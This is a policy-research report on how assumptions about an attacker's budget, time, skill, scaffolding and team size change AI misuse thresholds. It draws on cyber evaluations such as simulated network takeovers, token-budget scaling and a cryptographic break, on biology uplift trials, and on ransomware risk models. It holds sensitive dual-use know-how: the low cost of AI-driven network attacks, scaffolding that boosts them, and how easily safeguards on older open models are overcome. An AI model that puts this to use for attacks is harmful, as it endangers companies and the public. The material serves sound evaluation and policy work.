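In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, Martino Lena (2026) proposes a public taxonomy that would make developers' safety decisions visible without dictating them. To describe the attackers they assume, developers could fill in a form with entries for people, skills, months, money, equipment and computing power. Outsiders could then see, for example, that one company assumed an attacker with $5,000 and another assumed one with $500,000. A company could still choose an implausibly weak attacker, but it would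 have to defend that choice in public.

The better rule would combine this form with a few reference attackers defined in law. Every developer would test against these, so that results were comparable, and add any others its product required. The European Commission could start with guidance under the existing Code, because signatories must already match the capabilities of misuse actors in their tests and report how they did so. In California, where vague promises are safer for developers than exact ones, a similar change would probably need new legislation.

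## Cyber tests in which compute, time and scaffolding were varied

Two testers can reach opposite conclusions about whether a model can take over a company's network if one allows it 10 million tokens and the other allows 100 million. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has run models on simulated networks and recorded how far they got as they used more tokens.

### Token budgets on simulated networks

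AISI's simulation "The Last Ones" imitates a company network of about 20 machines. A complete attack takes 32 steps, from exploring the network to controlling all of it, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. Each run could use up to 100 million tokens.

Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a later version completed it twice as often and also completed Cooling Tower, a simulation that includes industrial systems. AISI then built harder networks. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. AISI announced on 1 December 2026, in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, that both models had solved it in every completed run.

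| Simulated network | Model | Attempts that completed the attack |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.6 | None of 10 (16 of 32 steps on average) |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, first version tested | 3 of 10 (22 steps on average) |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 3 of 10 |
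| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

AISI also tracked how much each model gained from a bigger token budget. *More compute, more capability* reports that no model completed The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million tokens. Mythos Preview was still improving at 100 million tokens, and AISI expects it would have improved further with more.

A run of 100 million tokens cost AISI about $85 with Opus 4.5 or Opus 4.6, according to The Decoder's *open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*. At that price, extending a test that stops at 10 million tokens, and finds that no model can complete the attack, to 100 million would cost less than $80 more.

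The tokens also have to go into one long run. Ten runs of 10 million tokens use as many tokens as one run of 100 million, but no model finished The Last Ones within its first 10 million. A threshold that stated an attacker's spending would therefore also need to specify the length of each attempt, or let testers divide the money however works best.

### Longer runs on separate tasks

AISI and the security company Irregular found a similar pattern when they gave models individual hacking tasks. They compared models released before November 2025 with models released during that month, and raised the limits to 50 million tokens in AISI's tests and 1,000 turns in Irregular's. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that models solved about 8% of its tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. The newer models gained more from the extra tokens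 than the older ones.

Each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points. A large budget therefore helps less than its size suggests, because an attacker with 100 times the testers' budget has fewer than seven extra doublings. But the first few doublings cost very little. At the 50-million limit, AISI's average run cost around $10 and its most expensive less than $60, which any amateur could afford.

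AISI has also measured the effect in human working time, by estimating how long each task would take an expert and finding the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. For the best models, this length rose from roughly 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens to 14 hours with 50 million, an increase of about seven times with 20 times as many tokens. The 14-hour figure is probably an extrapolation, because when AISI described these tasks earlier in 2026, the longest took 12 hours and only six took eight hours or more.

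Small budgets can also make progress look slower than it is. For models released over the past year, AISI estimates that the trend in task length is about 60% steeper with a budget of 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million. A developer that always tests with the same small budget may therefore learn late that its models are approaching a threshold.

More compute doesn't improve results on every task. On HealthBench, a set of medical questions, every model stopped improving within its usual budget. AISI thinks extra tokens help most where a model can check its own work, and notes that METR's results suggest weaker gains on some software engineering tasks.

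A sensible attacker would also choose the run length with the lowest cost per success, which is not necessarily the longest. Irregular proposes measuring this cost by dividing the total cost of all attempts by the number that succeed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a $10 run succeeds 5% of the time, a $40 run 40% of the time and a $160 run 50% of the time. The costs per success are $200, $100 and $320, so the $40 run is the best choice. AISI and Irregular found the same pattern in their own data, because very short runs rarely succeed and very long ones waste money on attempts that have already gone wrong. If developers published the lowest cost per success, readers could compare it directly with an attacker's budget.

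### What $36 bought in 2025

Before these tests, *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) examined how far attackers with very little money and no outside help could improve a hacking agent. The study used Qwen2.5-32B-Coder-Instruct, a model with downloadable weights, and allowed 8 hours on one H100, a high-end Nvidia chip, at an estimated cost of less than $36.

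On 36 puzzles from a competition for high school students, the agent originally solved 58% on a single attempt. With the extra compute, its score rose by more than 40% in relative terms, to at least 81%. The comparison favors the attacker because the improved score counts a puzzle as solved if any of several attempts succeeds. If the agent had had the same 58% chance on every puzzle, a second independent attempt alone would have raised its score to 82% (1 − 0.42^2).

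The gain depended on whether the attacker could reset the target after each failure. Against a live login page that locks intruders out, attackers have to improve the agent beforehand. That takes more computing, so spending $36 produced a much smaller gain.

Wei and colleagues also fine-tuned the model on 33 of its own successful solutions to practice puzzles, and it then did better on new puzzles of the same kind. Longer training made its answers more alike, which lowered its chance of success over many attempts. By contrast, OpenAI's extra training of gpt-oss produced no measurable gain on professional-level puzzles. gpt-oss was stronger to begin with and its test was harder, so fine-tuning may help most with easy tasks that a weaker model already solves some of the time.

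The puzzles and the model are now far behind the frontier. No model could complete AISI's expert-level tasks before April 2025, while Mythos Preview succeeded on 73% of attempts a year later. The 40% gain is therefore weak evidence of what $36 would buy today. The distinction between targets that an attacker can reset and targets that keep the effects of earlier attempts is still useful, because most later tests used resettable targets.

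### How much comes from scaffolding

The effect of scaffolding is harder to isolate. AISI could not determine precisely how much of the improvement came from scaffolding and how much from better models. Its long runs relied on a tool that compresses the model's history so that work can continue once the context is full. Meta's framework allows testers to stop at that point.

Wei and colleagues came closer because they kept the model fixed. In one experiment, a simple program gave the model its last failed attempt and had it rewrite its own instructions before trying again. This solved more puzzles than repeating the original instructions the same number of times, and needed only one extra request to the model per attempt. It was also the most effective of the five methods they compared within the $36 limit. The gain of more than 40% came from both the new instructions and the extra attempts,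 so scaffolding accounts for only part of it.

In another experiment, the model redesigned its whole workflow, including how it planned and used tools. The best new workflows beat the original on single attempts, but results varied widely between rounds, and the search used a lot of compute. An attacker who downloads someone else's workflow doesn't need compute for the search.

Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) gives a more dramatic example, though without a comparison group. A researcher asked Mythos Preview to improve the best attacks on weakened versions of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. In early runs, the model concluded that there was nothing to find. The researcher then told it that models tend to assume such problems are impossible and need a lot of prompting. The model rewrote its own scaffolding to search for new ideas, and after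 a few more short messages it found an attack on seven of the cipher's ten rounds that was 200 to 800 times faster than the previous best. The attack is still completely impractical, but a tester who had stopped after the early runs would have reported that the model couldn't do this kind of research.

### One researcher, 60 hours and $100,000

The same Anthropic report describes the attack on HAWK, a scheme for digital signatures, which computers use to check that a website or message is authentic. The US standards agency was considering HAWK as a standard that would resist attacks by quantum computers, and experts had reviewed it for two years. In about 60 hours, Mythos Preview found a symmetry in HAWK's mathematics that allows a faster attack. Earlier research had proved that an efficient way to find such a symmetry would allow an attack, but had left open whether HAWK had one that an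 attacker could find.

The attack effectively halves HAWK's key strength, so its designers would have to double the size of its keys to restore the original security. For HAWK-256, a small version, the expected number of steps needed to recover a key fell from 2^64 to 2^38. A computer that performed a billion such steps a second would take less than five minutes instead of 585 years. Larger keys are still impractical to break.

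If each doubling of an attacker's budget is worth one bit, as it was for the ciphers Blaze and colleagues studied, the 26 bits saved on HAWK-256 are equivalent to a 67-million-fold increase in budget (2^26). No attacker could buy enough computers to make up that difference, but Anthropic achieved the saving with about $100,000 in model usage.

RAND's scale gives several different grades for this project, depending on which column a reader looks at.

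| Resource | The HAWK project | Closest RAND grade |
|---|---|---|
| People | One researcher | OC1 or OC2 |
| Time | About 60 hours, over a week | OC1 |
| Money | About $100,000 | Between OC2 and OC3 |
| Researcher's skill | A background in theoretical computer science, but no expertise in this branch of cryptography | Unclear, because RAND grades skill at breaking into organisations |
| Skill shown in the result | An attack that expert reviewers had missed | Closest to OC5, whose attackers are years ahead of public knowledge |

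The $100,000 spent on computing is ten times the OC2 ceiling and a tenth of the OC3 ceiling. The researcher mostly managed the project, for example by advising the agents on how to keep track of ideas. RAND's grades assume that skill, staff and money rise together, since an organisation has to find and pay people with rare expertise, but in this case computing replaced most of the experts.

A framework that classified attackers by headcount would rate this project as amateur, while one that classified them by results would rate it near the top of the scale. Testers limited to $10,000 might have missed the attack, but we can't tell because Anthropic hasn't reported what the model would have found for a tenth of the money. HAWK is a single data point, and nobody knows how the result would change with more or less spending.

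The $100,000 also excludes the researcher's pay and the cost of any unsuccessful searches. An attacker might have to study several schemes before finding a weak one, since in Anthropic's other searches the model has so far produced only limited improvements on three well-known algorithms. If one in ten schemes had a flaw like HAWK's, finding it would cost about $1 million, the OC3 ceiling.

Checking a result can take longer than finding it. The AES attack can't be run in practice, so two Anthropic researchers spent nearly a month gaining confidence in an idea that the model had developed in a week. The HAWK attack runs from start to finish, so the model could demonstrate that it worked. Attackers who want a working break will mostly look for attacks they can run, and they won't need researchers to spend a month checking those.

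Once someone has published an attack, nobody else has to pay to discover it. The $100,000 is therefore a good estimate of what the first discoverer has to spend, but it overstates the cost of breaking a key afterwards.

### What real attackers appear to spend

Most of the attacks defenders see look much cheaper. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported in *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* in November 2026 that AI-assisted attacks had risen markedly since September. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the agency attributed the low cost largely to hacking frameworks that anyone can get, combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". These resellers offer unauthorised access to APIs, the connections through which software uses a model.

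Security professionals wrote these scaffolding frameworks to test their own defences. According to the FBI, both criminals and state-sponsored groups use Artex, the most prominent one. Developers' assumption that weak attackers have only simple scaffolding is out of date, because the good scaffolding is already public. Resold access weakens another assumption, since attackers may pay less than the list price and don't need an account in their own name.

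The NCSC puts no figure on "low cost", but the prices of AISI's tests give some idea. A run of 100 million tokens with Opus 4.5 cost $85, so RAND's OC1 budget of $1,000 would pay for 11 runs. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, got as far as Opus 4.5 on The Last Ones for about $46 a run, so the budget would pay for 21. DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $1.19 a run, which would allow 840 runs, but it completed fewer steps than Claude Sonnet 4.5.

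Actual break-ins seem to fit this range. *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (Johnson, 2026) quotes Eric Loui of the security company CrowdStrike, which is tracking dozens of groups that delegate decisions to AI agents. Many of them use older open models with safeguards that are easy to overcome. In an attack on a healthcare organisation in Argentina, the attacker named the target, gave rudimentary instructions and had a way in after 90 minutes. For comparison, *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (Thesis9, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run on Zero Energy took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50. At that rate, about $9 an hour, 90 minutes would cost about $14, and an older open model would probably cost less.

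Skilled attackers get more out of the same tools. According to Lawfare's summary of a report by OALABS Research, a single hacker used Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 to break into at least 14 companies in partly automated attacks. This might once have taken a small gang, so it is another case where the attacker's headcount and results correspond to different RAND grades.

This evidence is more informative about careless attackers than careful ones. The NCSC describes the frameworks as noisy and easy to detect, so defenders will notice them more often than a patient team that hides its work. The attacks it has seen also exploited known types of weakness, with tools that gave attackers no new abilities. Finding an unknown flaw, as in the HAWK project, may cost thousands of times more. A test budget of $50 would be fairly realistic for many of today's criminals, but far too small to show whether a model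 can help someone find unknown flaws.

### What happens when someone is defending

AISI's networks are easier to attack than those of most well-run companies. On The Last Ones and Cooling Tower, the model starts with network access, no security team responds, and actions that would set off an alarm have no consequences. Zero Energy has stronger controls, but no security team was watching there either, and a set-up error gave the model a head start. AISI had also disabled the models' cyber safeguards.

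Defenders can greatly reduce an attacker's success. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) set AI attackers against simulated networks with and without AI defenders. Depending on the network, the attackers succeeded 41% to 100% of the time without defenders and 0% to 55% of the time with them. A defender based on Opus 4.6 kept the attacker out of all 15 machines on a simulated military network. It was less effective on a company network, but still tripled the time the attacker needed and cut the number of compromised machines by 45%.

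On the company network, Opus 4.6 took about two hours to detect the attacker, and a smaller model took about 20 minutes. The fastest Zero Energy run lasted more than five hours. The networks differ, so the times aren't strictly comparable, but a defender that detected the attack as quickly would have had hours to respond. Current agents are also often unreliable, even without a defender. *AgentCyberRange* (2026) found that results varied greatly between runs, that agents struggled with long chains of steps after breaking in, and that they left warning signs when the target had defences.

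Defenders can limit how much a larger budget helps an attacker. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each attempt on a company has a 10% chance of success, and that 20% of failed attempts alert the defenders, who then close the way in for good. The chance of ever succeeding is then 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2), or about 36%, however much money the attacker has. On an undefended network, an attacker who keeps trying will almost certainly succeed. AISI's curves can keep rising with the budget partly because nothing in the simulation ends an attack early. On a defended network, the curve might level off much sooner, and testers would have to include defenders to find out where.

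That limit applies to one company, and many criminals don't mind which company they break into. If the same attacker tried ten similar companies with separate defences, they would have about a 99% chance of breaking into at least one (1 − 0.64^10). Extra money helps this attacker much more than it helps a spy who needs one particular network, so a cyber threshold should specify both how much the attacker can spend and how many targets they can choose from.

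## Biology studies in which expertise and time were varied

Computing costs so little in most biology tests that it hardly limits anyone. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest public trial of AI help in a laboratory up to that time. Its heaviest AI user consumed 1.4 million tokens in eight weeks, whereas AISI allowed 100 million for a single attack on a simulated network. At the price RAND gave for running a frontier model in 2024, 1.4 million tokens would cost less than $7.

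In biology, the debate about expertise and time is mostly about laboratory work. Someone growing cells may wait days to learn that an early step went wrong, and will notice only if they know what healthy cells look like. Researchers call this kind of skill "tacit knowledge" because people learn it through practice and find it hard to write down. If making a weapon requires a lot of tacit knowledge, a model that answers questions in text may not help a beginner much, however good the answers are.

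### Who counts as a novice

Studies use the word "novice" for quite different people. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) report a pilot study with staff at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices biology problems to solve on a computer.

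| Study | Participants | Working time | Setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | 153 people with at most two weeks' experience of the relevant laboratory work | 156 hours over eight weeks | Laboratory |
| Romero-Severson and colleagues | 10 employees with no such experience | About three days per attempt, up to two attempts | Laboratory |
| Zhang and colleagues | 10 people from non-scientific backgrounds, and 47 with science or engineering backgrounds who could program | Up to 13 hours on the longest tasks | Computer |

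Anthropic and OpenAI set their lower biology thresholds for people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, 81% of participants were undergraduates. Half came from biological fields, about a third from other sciences or engineering, and the rest from the humanities and other subjects. A biology graduate who had spent a term in a teaching laboratory would fit the thresholds but might be too experienced for the trial. The trial therefore left out the most able people the thresholds cover, who may also benefit most from a model.

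The participants were less skilled than many of the attackers in the thresholds but better equipped. They had a full laboratory, a stock of materials, AI models without the usual safety filters and, unlike a lone attacker, nothing to hide. Google's "low resourced" actor might have none of these advantages.

Zhang and colleagues recruited novices in biology, but some had already tested language models or written prompts for them. The study describes a few as "expert red teamers", people who specialise in finding ways to misuse a system. An attacker could have the same mix of skills, but a developer that defines its attacker by a science degree would overlook that person's skill with AI.

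### Eight weeks at the bench

Active Site, a research non-profit, ran the 153-person trial from June to August 2025. It randomly assigned 77 people to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to use the internet alone. Everyone worked without human help for four hours a day on tasks that resemble the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants had goals but no instructions, and could try each task as often as they liked. The scientists who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

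The study mainly measured how many people completed all three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four people with AI completed all three, as did five people without it. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* gives the success rates for each task.

| Task | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring tiny volumes of liquid | 82% | 78% |
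| Growing human cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5% | 7% |

None of these differences is statistically significant, so chance could plausibly explain each of them. The difference in growing cells came closest to significance, and people with AI also succeeded at that task about six days sooner. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the AI group's success rate in growing cells was significantly higher, at 80% against 62.5%.

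Only nine people completed the core tasks, so one or two lucky participants could have reversed the main result. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the groups' completion rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with AI cutting the completion rate to a quarter of its level without AI, or raising it from about 7% to 17%.

Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. The tasks were much harder than expected, so the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting one that tripled them. The trial is therefore good evidence against a very large effect but not against a moderate one.

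The researchers also combined all five tasks in a statistical model, which they chose after seeing how few people had finished. It suggests that AI multiplied the chance of success at a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. AI users were ahead at 21 of the 22 stages tracked within the tasks. This is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because anyone who reaches a late stage has also passed the earlier ones, so the comparisons largely count the same people.

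The Los Alamos pilot's result is in the same direction, but the pilot is far too small to settle anything. Three of the five people with AI completed a three-day procedure on the first attempt, compared with one of the five without. If AI made no difference, a gap at least that large in its favour would appear about a quarter of the time. An expert also helped people who got stuck, and the paper's totals for two attempts don't add up.

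### Untrained hands or bad advice

Hong and colleagues suggest that novices often can't recognise a wrong answer or think of the right follow-up question. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video can show a technique that text can only describe. While preparing their pilot, Romero-Severson and colleagues found that a version of ChatGPT with video and audio often told people to press a red button on equipment that had none, advice an experienced technician would have ignored.

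But inexperience with hands-on lab work explains only some of the failures. *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reports a reanalysis of the trial by SecureBio and RAND, which used participants' notebooks and conversations with the models. Before assembling DNA by hand, participants had to choose the right pieces and method, which they could do entirely on a computer.

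Much of the trouble in the AI group came before the hands-on work, at a stage where the models had often given wrong advice. The original analysis counted 56 people in the group as having requested the correct materials. Only 12 of them (21%) succeeded, which made the hands-on work look like the main obstacle, but many of the 56 had also requested wrong pieces. According to the notebooks, only 29 people used both the right pieces and the right method in their last attempt, and 12 successes out of 29 is 41%.

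Better advice might have raised the share of the AI group that completed the task to about 32%, compared with 18% of the internet-only group. This rough estimate assumes that all 60 people in the AI group who requested materials had planned correctly and that 41% of them, or about 25, had then succeeded. It is probably too high, because the people who did plan correctly may also have been more careful at the bench. And unless better advice had also helped with producing the virus, no more than 18% of the AI group could have completed all three core tasks.

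Some of SecureBio's scientists think people overestimate the barrier posed by hands-on skills. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) estimate that a beginner needs days to learn basic manual techniques with supervision, or weeks without it. Learning to carry out a documented procedure in the right order takes weeks to months, and learning to adapt one to local conditions takes months to years. The only skill that consistently takes years is diagnosing undocumented failures. They argue that the simplest route to misuse requires only the basic skills.

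These times come from the scientists' own experience rather than an experiment, and many of the students they cite had teachers. The trial supports part of their argument. After eight weeks, 55% of people without AI could grow human cells. The researchers had expected far fewer, because they thought the task relied on tacit knowledge. But only 12% of the same group could produce a harmless virus, so "basic laboratory skill" covers tasks of very different difficulty.

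### Larger gains on a computer

AI helped novices much more on tasks that required no hands-on work. Across eight sets of biology problems, Zhang and colleagues found that access to several leading models raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%. They describe this as 4.16 times more accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), but that figure is an odds ratio. Accuracy itself rose by a factor of about 3.4.

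On a test of practical virology questions, novices with AI scored 28%, novices without AI scored 5%, and experts without AI scored 22%. Novices with AI beat the experts on three of the four tests that had an expert score, but the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question, so more time might have changed the ranking.

The models often scored higher alone than novices did when using them. On one molecular biology test, the best model scored 49% by itself, while novices using AI scored 25%. Some novices evidently rejected correct answers or prompted the models poorly. Testing a model only with novices may therefore underestimate how much it could help someone who knows when to trust it.

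AI made no clear difference on one long virology task, where the internet-only group scored 58% and the AI group 53%. Every participant received the most important scientific paper on the subject, so a model that could find or explain it had less to add. Mistakes in the instructions and some refusals by models make this result less reliable, but it shows why the baseline needs to be defined as carefully as the novice.

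Nearly 90% of the participants with AI showed no sign of difficulty getting past the models' safeguards. A lack of jailbreaking skill was therefore not much of a barrier for these questions and 2025 models.

### Trials with experts

Older studies found that AI helped little with planning. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) cites an OpenAI test in which GPT-4 gave 100 participants at most a mild, non-significant advantage over using the internet. A RAND exercise found no significant difference between attack plans written with and without AI.

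Anthropic has since tested experts with much stronger models. The April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's report on its safety tests, included two trials with human participants. *Section 2*, an unofficial summary of the card, gives the main results. PhD-level biologists who used Mythos Preview to write virology protocols made 4.3 critical errors on average, compared with 6.6 for those who used Opus 4.6. Anthropic's February report gave 5.6 for Opus 4.6, but the summary attributes that figure to Opus 4.5. All these averages are well above 1.8, Anthropic's cut-off for ruling out the danger, and nobody wrote a complete protocol. In the other trial, on catastrophic scenarios, reviewers judged no plan both highly improved by AI and likely to succeed.

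Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5, from its next generation of models, had not reached the threshold for novel weapons, but said this was much less clear than before. It thought that without safeguards the model could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". MCNAIR, which reviewed the company's assessment of the later Mythos 5.1, urged Anthropic to run more evaluations with human participants.

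Anthropic now concentrates on experts because it already treats several of its models as able to help people with basic technical backgrounds. But its expert trials measure written plans, and the laboratory trials described above tested only novices. Laboratory work may remain a bottleneck even for experienced people. *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* (Hall, 2026) describes a report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT that found researchers using AI heavily but getting less help from it in the laboratory.

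Trials of expert teams would be harder to run. One of the novice trial's researchers, writing for METR (2026), notes that expert teams are difficult to recruit and that success at new research is difficult to define. The novice trial took four people more than a year and cost $1.9 million. That is almost twice RAND's budget ceiling for a crime syndicate's operation, although many academic groups could afford it.

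### More time, more people and better models

The participants' 156 hours in the laboratory amount to about 20 eight-hour days. Someone working full-time for a year would have roughly 12 times as long, and could also study in the evenings, which the trial's rules prohibited. Extra time could either narrow or widen the gap between the groups. AI users learned to grow cells sooner, but that advantage might shrink if everyone had long enough to learn. On the harder tasks, where most people in both groups failed, a longer trial might reveal an advantage that could not emerge in eight weeks.

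Working as a team could change the result more than AI did. If five people with AI each attempted every core task and the team needed only one success at each, the trial's success rates would give the team a 58% chance (1 − 0.84^5) of assembling the DNA, a nearly 100% chance of growing cells and a 63% chance of producing the virus. Its chance of completing all three would be about 37%, compared with 29% for five people without AI. The rates for individuals were 5% with AI and 7% without.

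This calculation assumes that team members succeed or fail independently and can hand their work to one another. It covers harmless tasks in a well-stocked laboratory, so it does not estimate anyone's chance of building a weapon. But it does show that a small group of novices is a very different attacker from a single novice, even if every member has the same skill and uses the same model.

Better training might also help. Everyone in the trial had four hours of instruction in using AI, yet 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture to a model. People who used AI more were not significantly better at growing cells, but those who asked the most questions may have been the ones who were struggling, so this doesn't prove that practice with AI is useless.

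Newer models may make some of this training unnecessary. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer made several of the mistakes that had misled participants, and handled badly written questions much better. They infer that a new trial could find greater uplift. This is reasonable, but people who get correct advice would still have to do the hands-on work.

The tasks in the trial were easier than a real attack in other ways. Participants did not have to find materials, set up a laboratory or join the steps into one project. Hong and colleagues had simplified some of the tasks, and the virus was easier to make than many others. A persistent group would have to overcome all of these obstacles, and the trial provides no evidence about how much AI would help with them.

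The trial is fairly reassuring about one inexperienced person with a few weeks and a mid-2025 model, since more than nine in ten participants failed to complete the core tasks even with a laboratory and materials provided. It is much weaker evidence about a group that can work for a year, divide the tasks and use late-2026 models. Such a group would plausibly gain more, but the case for this depends on the reanalysis, the computer-based studies and calculations like the one above. A developer whose threshold covers both kinds of attacker shouldn't use the trial to rule out risk from the group.

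Even a much larger effect on novices might not raise the overall danger proportionally. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasters associated a future finding of fivefold uplift with a doubled likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. One possible reason is that novices account for only part of that likelihood, which also includes accidents and skilled attackers.

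## What changes when a weaker or stronger attacker is assumed

Suppose a model succeeds in 1% of its attempts to break into a company, each attempt costs $50 in computing, and the attempts are independent. Suppose also that the developer considers the model dangerous if an attacker has at least a 50% chance of success. These numbers are invented, but any threshold based on an attacker's chance of success requires a similar calculation.

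If each attempt costs $50 and has an independent 1% chance of working, an attacker with $1,000 can pay for 20 attempts and has about an 18% chance that at least one works (1 − 0.99^20). An attacker with $10,000 can pay for 200 attempts and has an 87% chance. The chance passes 50% at the 69th attempt, which brings the total spent to $3,450. Two developers with the same correct measurements can therefore disagree, with the one that assumes a $1,000 budget calling the model safe and the one that assumes $10,000 calling it dangerous.

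| Attacker's budget | Chance at $50 an attempt | Chance at $5 an attempt | Chance at $50 if 60% of targets are out of reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 18% | 87% | 7% |
| $10,000 | 87% | Nearly 100% | 35% |
| $1 million | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% | 40% |

Falling prices can change the result even if the model and the attacker's budget stay the same. If the price of an attempt halved every six months, the attacker with $1,000 would pass 50% after about 11 months and reach 87% after about 20. When this happens, a developer can restrict a model it offers as a service, but it can't recall weights people have already downloaded.

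The last column assumes that the model can never break into 60% of companies, and that attackers can't tell in advance which ones. The success rate then never exceeds 40%, so the model stays below the threshold at any budget. When a model fails a test, the developer needs to know whether more attempts could have succeeded, because a richer attacker is more dangerous only if they could.

### How many attackers there are

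Many attackers with small budgets can together cause more harm than a few with large ones. Suppose 100 attackers have $1,000 each, ten have $10,000 each, and each attacks a different company. At $50 an attempt, the first group can expect about 18 successful break-ins and the second about 9. Each group has $100,000 in total, enough for 2,000 attempts, but the richer attackers make many more attempts on each company, and a second success against the same company adds nothing. The richer attackers' break-ins would each have to do about twice as much damage for the two groups to cause equal harm.

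The balance shifts as the model improves:

| Chance of success per attempt | Expected break-ins by 100 attackers with $1,000 | Expected break-ins by 10 attackers with $10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| 1% | 18 | 9 |
| 10% | 88 | 10 |

A developer that considers only the richer group will notice the danger early but underestimate how fast it grows. When the success rate rises from 1% to 10%, that group's break-ins increase only from 9 to 10, while total break-ins rise from 27 to 98.

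A large initial cost can reverse this result. If attackers must spend $5,000 on equipment before their first attempt, those with $1,000 can't start. The richer attackers can still afford 100 attempts each and expect about six successes between them. Biological attacks are probably closer to this case than cyberattacks are, because they require a laboratory and materials.

### What a published risk model assumes

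Researchers have begun to replace invented numbers like these with estimates. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) describes two main approaches. One is to estimate the risk of specific scenarios step by step. The other is to use Bayesian networks, diagrams of linked quantities in which the probability of each depends on the ones that feed into it. Jackson and colleagues recommend these networks for setting cyber thresholds because they can combine different kinds of evidence and researchers can update them as more arrives.

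*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) combines the two approaches. The project, led by SaferAI, models nine scenarios with attackers on RAND's scale, ranging from OC1 amateurs who send fraudulent emails to OC5 spies who target a weapons manufacturer. Each model multiplies the number of attackers by their attempts per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage from each success.

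One scenario concerns ten-person gangs, at roughly RAND's OC3 grade, that lock and steal the data of small and medium-sized firms. These are the estimates without AI:

| Factor | Most likely value | Range (5th to 95th percentile) |
|---|---|---|
| Number of gangs | 10 | 1 to 40 |
| Attempts per gang per year | 200 | 75 to 500 |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 6.4% | Given only for each step |
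| Ransom per success, averaged over victims who pay and those who don't | $165,000 | $50,000 to $400,000 |
| Victim's recovery cost per success | $650,000 | $300,000 to $1.5 million |

Multiplying the most likely values gives about 128 successful attacks and $102 million of damage a year. Each attack has a 6.4% chance of success because it must complete nine steps, each with at least a 50% chance, such as getting into the network (60%), running malicious code (50%) and gaining higher privileges (70%).

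The estimate of ten gangs depends on several assumptions. Murray and colleagues start with about 700 groups that rent ransomware from larger criminal organisations, and assume that 200 of them have around ten members. They then narrow these down to the gangs that attack firms of the right size, steal and lock data, and get in through software flaws. If there were 40 such gangs instead of ten, the estimated damage would be four times as high.

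The gang's budget of about $1 million has little direct effect on the number of attempts. Murray and colleagues found that tools and services cost only thousands of dollars a month. Working time was the tighter limit, since an average attempt takes four to five person-days. From this they estimated that a gang could make about 150 attempts a year, then settled on 200 because two other methods gave 350 and 400. In this scenario, a model that did most of the gang's work could increase the number of attempts more than extra money would.

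To estimate the effect of AI, Murray and colleagues asked nine human experts about this one scenario and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 simulate five kinds of security specialist for all nine scenarios. In the simulated estimates, the best AI of late 2025 would raise a gang's most likely number of attempts only from 200 to about 215 a year, because of the risk of detection and a lack of infrastructure. It would also raise the number of gangs from 10 to about 12. The human experts expected much larger increases in total damage, some more than ten times as large.

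Even the simulated specialists' estimate of annual damage with late-2025 AI ranges from about $9 million at the 5th percentile to $1.7 billion at the 95th. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions, and the companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), calls the field "still in its infancy". The models also leave out safeguards and any new defences that companies might adopt.

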